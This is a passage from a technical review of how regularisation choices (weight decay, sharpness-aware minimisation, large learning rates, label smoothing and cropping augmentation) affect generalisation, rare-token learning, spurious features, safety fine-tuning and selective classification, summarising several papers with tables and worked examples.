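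On data seen only once, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. It gave a lower loss only when the data was repeated enough. With 250 million distinct tokens and the largest compute budget tested on them, perplexity was 20.34 with a decay of 1.0 and 23.13 with 0.1. The two models also differed in size and number of passes, because the researchers used the configuration their formula recommended for each decay setting.

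These experiments show that decay reduces overfitting on repeated data, but they don't show how. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so stronger decay probably also raised the effective learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism, based on image classifiers trained for many passes over the data. Decay combined with a large learning rate kept the classifiers' updates noisy, and they argue that this noise moves training towards solutions that generalise better. Some of their runs ended with the same training loss and weight size but different test errors, so small weights alone can't explain the benefit.

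### The best decay before and after fine-tuning

Pretraining loss may also be the wrong thing to optimise. Han and colleagues studied plasticity, which they define as a pretrained model's ability to learn from further training. They compared 38 models in five groups. The groups trained on 20 tokens per parameter follow a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget. The group trained on 140 tokens per parameter is "overtrained". Developers often choose to overtrain a smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

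| Model | Tokens per parameter | Decay values tested | Best for pretraining loss | Best after reasoning fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 10 values from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 10 values from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 11 values from 0 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

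In four of the five groups, the best weight decay after fine-tuning was higher than the best weight decay for pretraining loss. For the shorter OLMo-2 runs, 1.0 was the highest value tested, so the true optimum could be higher.

The lower optimal weight decay in the longer OLMo-2 runs fits the moving-average account. These runs took about 100,000 steps, compared with 14,000 for the shorter ones, at the same peak learning rate of 0.0004. In both cases, the decay that minimised pretraining loss gives the moving average a memory of between a quarter and a third of the run. The agreement is partly luck, because the researchers tested few values in the longer runs. For the Llama-2 models, the fraction ranges from about a sixth to more than four fifths.

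The results for Llama-2 4B conflict with those of Lovelace and colleagues, who found that a weight decay of 1.0 did worse than 0.1 in a single pass through the data. Different learning rates and run lengths could explain this, since the effect of weight decay depends on the product of the learning rate η and the decay coefficient λ.

The two goals conflict most clearly in the overtrained group. Pretraining loss was lowest with decay of 0.1 (2.6088, compared with 2.6208 for 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0), but both models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

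Before fine-tuning, strong decay still came with lower scores on five tests of language understanding and common sense, where the three models averaged 61%, 60% and 56%. Han and colleagues conclude that decay doesn't seem to affect this kind of performance, but the five-point drop at a decay of 1.0 suggests that it can.

They describe the effect on plasticity as causal because only the decay varied within each group. This is largely right, but in two of the groups the model with decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project, so those comparisons may be slightly less exact. The direction of the effect also held when they varied the learning rates, the batch size and the decay used in fine-tuning.

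Their explanations for it are correlational, as they acknowledge. As decay rose, the rank of the attention matrices fell, and simple classifiers could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the model's activations. The gap between training and validation loss also narrowed, although the models had seen each text only once. This is some evidence that decay can still regularise in one-pass training. But all three changes happened together, and any of them could be a by-product rather than a cause.

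### Adaptability and safety training

One of the twelve fine-tuning tasks was safety training. Han and colleagues mixed 20,000 general instructions with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples of safe responses, so safety examples made up about 1.5% to 9% of the data. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, and a separate scoring model rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 4. They report that weight decay above 0.1 during pretraining improved results on this task too.

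A model that learns safe behaviour more easily might also unlearn it more easily when someone fine-tunes it again, whether on harmful data or on harmless data for another purpose. Han and colleagues did not test this, and no other published experiment appears to have done so.

Their closest evidence concerns general knowledge. They compared scores on the five language tests before and after fine-tuning on reasoning, and found that more adaptable models sometimes kept less of their earlier abilities. Refusing harmful requests may not follow the same pattern, though. A more adaptable model might also learn safety more thoroughly from the same examples, which might make that safety harder to remove.

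Any such effect would come mostly from the pretrained weights, because decay does very little during fine-tuning. Han and colleagues fine-tuned most models at a learning rate of 0.00001. With λ = 0.1, decay then acts over a timescale of a million steps, while training on their largest reasoning dataset took fewer than 20,000.

A direct test would take models that differ only in pretraining weight decay and train each to the same harmfulness score. It would then fine-tune them all on the same new data and measure how quickly the score rises. If the starting scores differed, a model that began safer could look more durable just because its score had to rise further to reach the same level of harm.

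### Rare tokens

The average loss can also hide which tokens a model has failed to learn. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained four models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on two datasets of IMDB film reviews, one with 25,000 reviews and the other with 75,000. They varied weight decay between 0 and 2, using five random seeds for each setting.

They compared two ways of averaging the loss. The usual average counts every token occurrence, so common tokens dominate it. Their token-balanced average finds the mean loss for each distinct token, then averages those means equally. Suppose "the" occurs 1,000 times with a loss of 0.05 and "mullet" occurs once with a loss of 2. The usual average is about 0.052, and the balanced one is 1.025.

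| Weight decay | Usual average loss | Token-balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the usual average loss by 0.017 and the balanced average loss by 0.097, more than doubling the balanced average. Most of the increase came from rare tokens, and the loss on the most common tokens hardly changed. Because the runs differed only in weight decay, this is evidence that weight decay caused the increase for these models on this data.

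Pinto and colleagues support the result with a theory of a simplified model in which training can freely adjust the internal features of each text. If the features and the output weights both carry an L2 penalty of strength λ, the model doesn't learn tokens that occur fewer than roughly λ²N² times, where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.001, the threshold is 100 occurrences. Doubling λ raises it to 400. A rare token contributes little to the total loss, so if it is rare enough, the weights needed to predict it would increase the penalty by more than they reduce the loss. The theory also assumes that the model has at least as many internal dimensions as there are tokens in its vocabulary, whereas the OLMo-2 model above has 2,048 dimensions and about 100,000 tokens.

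There are good reasons to doubt that the measured effect carries over to ordinary pretraining. At the usual decay of 0.1, the balanced loss rose by only 0.004. The losses in the table are also all very low and measured on training data. With 64 reviews per step for 10,000 steps, the models passed through the smaller dataset about 25 times and nearly memorised it. The experiment therefore measured how well they remembered rare words in familiar reviews rather than how well they predicted them in new text.

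Weight decay of λ = 0.1 can shrink weights more in a real pretraining run than λ = 1.0 could in the IMDB experiment. The learning rate in that experiment never exceeded 0.00005, so decay of 1.0 would shrink a weight that received no other updates by at most 39% over the run. In the longer OLMo-2 runs, decay of 0.1 could shrink such a weight by as much as 98%. But pretraining also uses more data, so rare tokens get more updates that can counteract the decay. The rarest group in the IMDB experiment contained tokens that occurred one to three times, while a token that makes up one in every 100 million would occur about 2,100 times in the 210 billion tokens of an OLMo-2 run. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

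Developers also vary decay between layers. OLMo-2 exempts its input embeddings, the table of weights that represents each token as it enters the model. This may protect rare tokens in that table, but the theory of Pinto and colleagues concerns the output layer. Some models use one table for both input and output, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that applying decay to such a shared table helped when data was repeated. That result is based on ordinary validation performance, which could hide worse performance on rare tokens.

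Decay may not be the main cause of poor performance on rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) trained a small model on artificial text whose true probabilities were known. Rare tokens typically received about a tenth of their true probability under AdamW with decay, and only about a fifteenth under Adam without it. The problem depended on β₂, which controls how far back the optimiser averages squared gradients. It was severe at 0.95, the value Han and colleagues used in all their pretraining runs, and too small to measure at 0.999.

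Later work has cited the IMDB finding more often than it has retested it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, cites it as a bias that total training loss hides, but studies a different question. The missing experiment would compare token-balanced loss on new text across large models that differ only in pretraining weight decay. Han and colleagues have already trained suitable models, so most of the work would be in evaluating them and reporting the loss by subgroup as well as on average.

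## Sharpness-aware minimisation and large learning rates

Unlike weight decay, which acts on the size of the weights, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) acts on the shape of the loss around them. SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds extra steps to training to find flat minima, where the loss barely changes if the weights move a short distance, rather than sharp ones, where it rises steeply. Developers usually choose a large learning rate for speed, but it can also change which solution training reaches.

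### The SAM update

Each SAM update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current weights w.
2. Move a fixed distance ρ uphill, to w̃ = w + ρg/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again at w̃.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary step with the gradient from w̃, so that w_new = w − η∇L(w̃).

This takes two gradient computations per update, so SAM costs about twice as much as ordinary training.

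The one-weight loss ½hw² shows why SAM's uphill step matters. Here h is the curvature, so a larger h means a sharper minimum. From a positive w, gradient descent uses the gradient hw, while SAM uses h(w + ρ). The extra hρ doesn't shrink as w approaches the minimum, so SAM keeps stepping across it. With the learning rate η and ρ both at 0.1, the weight eventually alternates between about ±0.005 if h = 1, but between ±0.1 if h = 10. SAM therefore can't settle as close to a sharp minimum as to a flat one. If a network has many connected solutions that fit the training data perfectly, the repeated overshooting can move the weights towards flatter ones.

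### Why flatness doesn't fully explain SAM

Flat minima are thought to generalise better because new data gives a slightly different loss surface from the training data, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly where the surface is flat. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) cites a large comparison in which sharpness measures correlated with generalisation better than any other kind of measure tested.

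But two networks can compute the same function and differ in sharpness. Suppose a model outputs the product of two weights, a × b, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but the loss's largest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

There are also several ways to measure sharpness. Wen and colleagues analysed three of them and found that each favours different minima. The table applies their results to three invented minima, each with two curved directions. Curvatures are in brackets, and lower scores are better.

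| Measure | What determines the score | A (6, 5) | B (8, 2) | C (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the worst direction | Largest curvature | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rise along the gradient | Smallest non-zero curvature | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Average rise in random directions | Sum of curvatures | 11 | 10 | 11 |

SAM's designers wanted to minimise the rise in the worst direction. That takes a lot of computation, so they used the rise along the gradient instead, then simplified its derivative to get the four steps above. Wen and colleagues prove that if each step uses the whole dataset, the resulting algorithm minimises the rise in the worst direction rather than the rise along the gradient, because the gradient gradually lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. If each step uses a single example, it minimises the average rise. Neither result necessarily holds for the batch sizes in between,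 which developers use in practice. The proofs also assume a small ρ and a small learning rate.

The original theoretical guarantee has a similar gap. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, point out that it covers moves in random directions, not the uphill move that SAM makes. They propose that SAM keeps a network from learning noise early in training, an explanation that doesn't depend on curvature. In their simplified image data, one patch carries the signal and the rest are noise. SGD generalises only if the signal grows with the fourth root of the number of dimensions (a factor of 10 for 10,000 dimensions), while a roughly constant signal is enough for SAM.

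### Balancing easy and hard features

Another explanation concerns simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple functions or features over complex ones. When an easy feature already predicts the label, a network may learn little about a harder one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that SAM reduces this bias in two ways. SAM's uphill step raises the loss on examples that the network already fits well, so examples count more equally in the gradient. The step also reduces the final-layer weights on well-learned features, which slows further learning of those features.

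They trained image classifiers on four datasets, each with two features that predict the label. They then trained a simple classifier for each feature to identify it from the network's final internal layer, using new data in which the two features were uncorrelated. The table gives the simple classifiers' error rates in per cent, averaged over four runs. "Easy" means the feature that SGD-trained networks represented better.

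| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-MNIST (photos and digits) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST (clothing and digits) | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

SAM improved the hard feature in every dataset, although the differences for Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST are within the variation between runs. In those two datasets the easy feature improved more than the hard one, so "balancing" is only a partial description. The hard feature in Waterbirds is the background, which is spurious when the task is to identify the bird. Better features help a developer who later retrains the final layer on balanced data, but they don't show which feature the original model uses for its answers.

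A theoretical analysis from 2026 makes the effect more precise. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied a linear classifier in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. For a single training example, they prove that the coefficient of a feature with scale s grows at a relative rate of

2s(1 − ρs/n)

where n increases with the size of the weights. Without SAM, the rate is 2s, so the larger feature always grows faster.

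In the two-feature problem, x₁ has scale 1 and the spurious x₂ has scale 2. With ρ = 1 and n = 2, the rate is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The rates are equal at n = 3, and by n = 10 they are 1.8 for x₁ and 3.2 for x₂. SAM therefore learns the reliable feature first and shifts to the spurious one as the weights grow. If training reaches zero loss and the ratio between the coefficients settles to a fixed value, the final classifier relies on x₂ alone, as with gradient descent. The result therefore depends on when training stops. It also depends on the features' units, because SAM favours the feature with the smaller scale early on, whether or not it is the reliable one. If the initial weights are too small, they shrink to zero and the model learns nothing.

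Moon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Heat maps showed that the SAM-trained network gave relatively more weight to background pixels than one trained with gradient descent. This comparison is only visual, but it illustrates that weak features can be irrelevant.

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that SAM strengthens simplicity bias. They call a solution simple if it uses few features and shares them across many examples. Their theory concerns which minima are stable once training is near them, and it predicts that SAM leaves complicated minima more readily than SGD does. In a small two-layer network, the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the features fell slightly, from about 6.2 with SGD to 5.6 with the strongest SAM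 setting. However, SAM also halved a measure of how similar the loss's curvature is across examples, whereas the theory predicts that SAM favours solutions where this similarity is high.

Both accounts could be right. Chang and Khanna used a label rule in which only two inputs matter, whereas both features in the 2024 experiments predicted the label. SAM could encourage a network to learn more of the predictive features and fewer of the irrelevant ones. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and such an effect wouldn't protect against spurious features, because they predict the label in training.

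Reducing simplicity bias isn't always desirable. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that models tend to do better when the strength of the bias suits the task. Dragutinović and colleagues' earlier experiments with a misleading pixel also suggest this.

### Why SAM failed in language modelling

SAM improved many image classifiers, but it made language models slightly worse. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

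Training can lower sharpness by changing how the scores depend on the weights, so that a small change in the weights has less effect on the function, or by changing the scores themselves. With two possible answers, the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A model can therefore lower its sharpness by becoming more confident, even when it is wrong.

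Singh and colleagues measured how much the scores and the function itself each contributed to the gradient of sharpness during training. The two contributions were similar for most of training in image models, but in language models the scores contributed far more after the first few steps. The two also tended to oppose each other, so lowering sharpness through the scores could make the function less smooth.

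Functional-SAM modifies SAM to stop it from reducing sharpness through the scores. The gradient of the loss combines how the loss depends on the scores with how the scores depend on the weights. SAM computes both at the nearby point, while Functional-SAM computes only the second there and takes the first from the original weights. The best version also rescales the uphill move using AdamW's running averages, so that the move and the update use the same measure of distance.

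The table gives the loss on held-out web text for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Functional-SAM with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Numerical failure | 2.61 |

Functional-SAM's improvement over AdamW is consistent but falls from 0.06 in the smallest model to 0.02 in the two largest. The methods ran for the same number of steps, so Functional-SAM used about twice the computation. AdamW might have closed the gap if it had used as much.

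Sharpness measurements from the 24-million-parameter models are further evidence against treating flatness as the goal. The largest curvature was 10.6 with AdamW, 6.2 with the modified method and 2.7 with SAM, so SAM found the flattest solution by this measure, but it also had the highest loss. By the sum of curvatures, however, the modified method was flattest at 2,687, compared with 3,325 for SAM and 4,898 for AdamW.

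### Simplicity bias in language model fine-tuning

Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, extended the feature-learning account to a simplified transformer. The model learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Early in training, the weight v for a feature of strength λ grows at a rate proportional to λ²v² with gradient descent. With SAM the rate is proportional to

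λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v

The second term slows every feature, but it slows the strong ones proportionally more, so learning times become more even. The proof doesn't guarantee a large effect. Suppose one feature is eight times as strong as another, the weights start at 0.1 and end at λ^(−1/3), and ρ is 0.043. SAM then lengthens the learning time by about 47% for the stronger feature and 43% for the weaker one.

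Applying the idea with SAM itself took too much compute. When Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, Functional-SAM gave a lower loss than AdamW but needed about six times as long and twice the memory, and they had to stop the run before it finished.

They tried to get the same benefit by changing the data. They briefly trained a 70-million-parameter model on 262,000 maths problems, identified the roughly 38% of examples that it learned slowly, and repeated those examples when fine-tuning larger models. This raised accuracy on maths tests by up to 18% in relative terms, with both AdamW and Muon. Repeating the same number of random examples made little difference, and repeating easy ones reduced accuracy, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

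These gains came from repeating hard examples, not from SAM, so they are consistent with the theory but don't show that SAM would have the same effect in these models. Mislabelled examples are also slow to learn, so this method could amplify errors in noisier data.

### Large learning rates and spurious features

In deep networks, the learning rate, or step size, can greatly affect which perfect fit gradient descent reaches, though it doesn't in the two-feature problem.

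Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested this on data where an easy spurious feature usually agrees with the label. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour matches the digit in 97.5% of training images, and a model can't classify the other 2.5% correctly from colour alone. In the test data, colour and digit are unrelated. Most of the networks trained at a constant learning rate, with no weight penalty, until they classified every training example correctly. Differences in their test accuracy therefore reflect which perfect fit to the training data each network reached.

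The table gives the lowest and highest average test accuracies across the learning rates tried. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Spurious feature | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Colour | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image corruption | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
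| MNIST-CIFAR | Object | Digit | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object | Digit | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |

On CelebA, a large learning rate raised a pretrained image transformer's accuracy from 40.9% to 48.2% on the group of faces it handled worst. In ordinary photo datasets, networks trained with large learning rates also relied less on backgrounds. Barsbey and colleagues infer that part of the known benefit of large learning rates comes from reducing reliance on spurious features that nobody has labelled.

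The fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR clearly departs from this pattern, with almost no change. Its learning rates spanned only a tenfold range, compared with 250-fold for the ResNet-18, and its training data contained more exceptions, so the two rows aren't directly comparable.

Tuning other settings often worked about as well as tuning the learning rate. With a ResNet-18 on Double MNIST, tuning the learning rate gave at best 96.4%, while a smaller batch size reached 96.6% and an L2 penalty 97.1%. On MNIST-CIFAR, the L2 penalty reached 47.1%, close to the 47.5% from tuning the learning rate, but an adaptive form of SAM reached only 34.1%. A high learning rate combined with an L2 penalty did best on all three datasets in this comparison.

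### Confident mistakes on exceptional examples

In the proposed mechanism, the network first learns the spurious feature because it is easier to learn. It then classifies most examples correctly but gets the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes the weights and output scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in both its correct and incorrect answers.

Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's loss is ln(1 + e^m) if the wrong answer's score leads by m, which is close to m when m is large. If the right answer leads by m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. Suppose a batch of 1,000 examples contains 25 exceptions and every lead has the same size. The exceptions account for about 10% of the total loss when m = 1, 95% when m = 5 and over 99.9% when m = 10. Training then acts as if the developer had given the exceptions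 more weight, and the resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions separately.

Test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that the exceptions reached during training, which supports this account. An experiment that controlled the share directly would give stronger evidence, and Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a complete explanation. They also found evidence against a rival account, in which large learning rates make the average losses on ordinary and exceptional examples more equal. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the losses were closer to equal at low learning rates.

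The high learning rate mattered mainly at the start of training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, models kept almost all of the benefit when the rate was lowered from 0.1 to 0.001 by step 1,000. Like weight decay, a high learning rate can therefore have effects that last after training stops using it.

If this mechanism is right, a large learning rate can help only when the training data contains some exceptions. The two-feature problem has none, so no example there penalises reliance on x₂. Mislabelled examples would also produce confident errors, and they would affect the loss in the same way as genuine exceptions. All of these experiments used classifiers. The effect of the learning rate on emergent misalignment in language models is a separate question, covered later.

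Developers who tune such settings on ordinary validation data may miss the ones that reduce reliance on spurious features. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove that, for linear regression with an L2 penalty, the penalty strength with the lowest test loss on familiar data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

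## Label smoothing and data augmentation

Label smoothing and data augmentation usually raise the average accuracy of image classifiers, and many standard training recipes include both. Each can also cause harm that average accuracy doesn't show. Label smoothing makes a model's confidence less useful for identifying its wrong answers, and augmentation can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while most improve.

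### Softened targets and selective classification

A classifier normally trains on hard labels, which give the right class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a small share α of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The right class then has a target of 1 − α + α/K, and each other class has α/K. With 10 classes and α = 0.1, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Pushing a predicted probability all the way to 1 no longer reduces the loss, which discourages overfitting.

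In selective classification, a model may withhold an answer when its confidence is low. A diagnostic system could, for example, pass uncertain scans to a doctor. Most systems use the highest softmax probability as the model's confidence and answer only when it exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those answers.

Selective classification depends on right answers getting higher confidence than wrong ones, whereas calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. If a model is right 80% of the time and its confidence is always 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. Another model might have 99.9% confidence when right and 99% when wrong. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would remove every error.

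### How smoothing weakens the ranking

With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a class's score is p − t, where p is the model's probability for that class and t is the target. The optimiser moves the score in the opposite direction, so a larger positive gradient lowers the score more. The table shows the gradient for the model's top-scoring class, with 10 classes and smoothing of 0.1.

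| Top class | Hard label | Smoothed label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | p − 1 | p − 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Wrong | p | p − 0.01 | −0.01 |

Compared with hard labels, smoothing pushes the top score down by 0.09 more when the top class is correct and by 0.01 less when it is wrong. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the effect on the other classes' scores matters too. When the top class is correct, its lead over every other class shrinks by 0.10. When it is wrong, smoothing also lowers the correct class's score by 0.09, so the top class's lead over the correct class grows by 0.10.

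*MaxSup* (2025) calls this second effect error amplification and proposes penalising the largest score instead of the right class's score, so that the penalty is the same for right and wrong answers. The method improved accuracy on ImageNet, but that doesn't show that it restores the ranking.

The gradients alone don't prove that the final ranking gets worse. A model that matched its softened targets perfectly would turn a true probability of 0.9 into 0.82 and one of 0.6 into 0.55, leaving their order unchanged. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) argue that the damage arises because models fit some inputs better than others. Suppose a model is 80% confident about two groups of images, but is right on 95% of one group and only 50% of the other. Smoothing adds an average downward push on the top score of 0.085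 for the first group and 0.04 for the second, so it reduces confidence more for the group the model classifies more accurately.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Xia and colleagues trained two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S-16). They also trained DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the model labels every pixel. Within each comparison, they varied only the strength of label smoothing. Smoothing could slightly improve accuracy when the models had to classify every input, but it made them worse at selective classification, and stronger smoothing did more harm. When the permitted error rate on ImageNet was 1%, the models trained with smoothing had to abstain on almost every image.

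In one street scene, models trained with and without label smoothing both misclassified part of a pavement as road. The model trained without smoothing had much lower confidence in the error, so a system that rejects low-confidence predictions could have caught it.

The researchers then tested the ImageNet models on a mixture of 40,000 ordinary photos and 50,889 sketches of the same classes. The models had not trained on sketches and were much less accurate on them. The table shows the number of errors among each model's 9,088 most confident answers (10% coverage).

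| Smoothing | ResNet-50, photos | ResNet-50, sketches | ViT-S-16, photos | ViT-S-16, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

At the common setting of 0.1, the ResNet-50 made almost twice as many confident errors on photos and four times as many on sketches. Abstention is most useful on unfamiliar inputs such as sketches. The transformer showed the same pattern less strongly, even though its training also used SAM.

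Selective classification was also worse in smaller experiments on CIFAR-100 photos, customer records and film reviews. The effect was weaker on the customer records. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because the networks fit this simpler data more evenly, but the models made so few errors that the estimates are imprecise.

### Correcting the ranking after training

The proposed correction, logit normalisation, needs no retraining. It divides the scores by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the model's confidence. The size measure is a p-norm, (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), and the developer chooses p on validation data.

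If the two leading scores are 3 and 1 for one image and 5 and 3 for another, softmax gives both top answers a probability of 88%, ignoring the other classes. Normalisation with p = 2 gives them 0.95 and 0.86, so it ranks the answer with the larger top score lower. This helps because, in the smoothed models, wrong answers tended to have larger top scores than right answers with the same softmax confidence.

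Normalisation recovered most of the lost performance in the smoothed models but made little difference to those trained on hard labels, where right and wrong answers had similar top scores at a given confidence. Both results support the proposed mechanism. The explanation is incomplete because the gradients apply to individual updates on training examples, and we can't predict from them how much the ranking will change on new examples.

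Many public ImageNet classifiers are accurate but rank their errors poorly, and Xia and colleagues found that many of these had used label smoothing. Smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers don't always mention it, so a developer who downloads such a model may not know to apply the correction.

### Label smoothing in language models

Recent work on label smoothing in language models has mostly studied calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses) makes models overconfident. They fine-tuned three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1, and tested each resulting model on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

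They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Smoothing lowered it in all 27 comparisons and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. After training on one dataset, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, of 5.0 percentage points without smoothing and 1.2 with it. For Gemma 2 2B, the error fell from 34.1 to 2.0.

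Smoothing helped the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 less. Huang, Lu and Zeng prove a limit on how confident a model can be, which is stricter for models with small internal representations and large vocabularies, and smoothing can't help a model that isn't overconfident. Gemma 2 2B improved the most, even though it is small and has a very large vocabulary. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to a cap on the model's scores, but by their formula, smaller scores should make high confidence harder to reach.

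In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data from widely used languages and tested them in up to 42 languages. Confidence rose even in languages absent from the fine-tuning data, such as Yoruba, without a matching gain in accuracy. On the 42-language test, label smoothing reduced Gemma 2 2B's calibration error from 31.7 to 4.4 points in one comparison. On a harder test with up to ten options per question, it reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error only from 15.9 to 15.3.

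These results don't show that smoothing makes it safer to rely on a language model's decision to abstain. As *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains, models that can abstain typically answer when an uncertainty score is below a threshold, so they depend on how the score ranks their answers. The gradient argument also applies to each predicted token. With 100,000 possible tokens and smoothing of 0.1, the extra push is almost exactly 0.1 when the top token is right and almost zero when it is wrong.

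Nobody appears to have tested whether label smoothing harms abstention in current language models. The closest evidence is the film-review experiment by Xia and colleagues, which used LSTMs, an older type of network, and much stronger smoothing (0.6). A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model with and without smoothing and compare error rates at equal coverage.

### Cropping and accuracy on individual classes

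The most common augmentation for ImageNet is random resized cropping. At each training step, it cuts a random rectangle from each photo and resizes it to a standard size, while the label stays the same. By default, the rectangle can cover as little as 8% of the image.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, varied the minimum share of an image that random cropping could keep, from 100% (no cropping) down to 8%. They trained 20 ResNet-50 models at each setting. Average accuracy rose with stronger cropping, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so each drop is about 11 more misclassified images.

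The harm carried over to a new task. The researchers froze the trained networks and fitted a new final layer to identify species in iNaturalist, a collection of nature photos. Cropping during the original training reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. The model with the best average accuracy on ImageNet could therefore be a bad choice for someone interested in that species.

Such large drops affect few classes, and the evidence of harm varies by architecture. For each class, Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cropping had improved accuracy. They could reject it at 99% confidence for 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50, 0.7% with a vision transformer and none with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Chance alone could produce rejections for up to about 1% of classes, so this test gives clear evidence of harm only for ResNet-50.

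The researchers first attributed the harm to differences in how much of an image a network needs to recognise each class. Existing networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the image, but began to fail on others when only half remained. For those classes, cropping adds examples whose labels no longer match what they show. However, accuracy on the harmed classes still fell when the researchers stopped cropping images from those classes.

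### Ambiguous labels and overlapping classes

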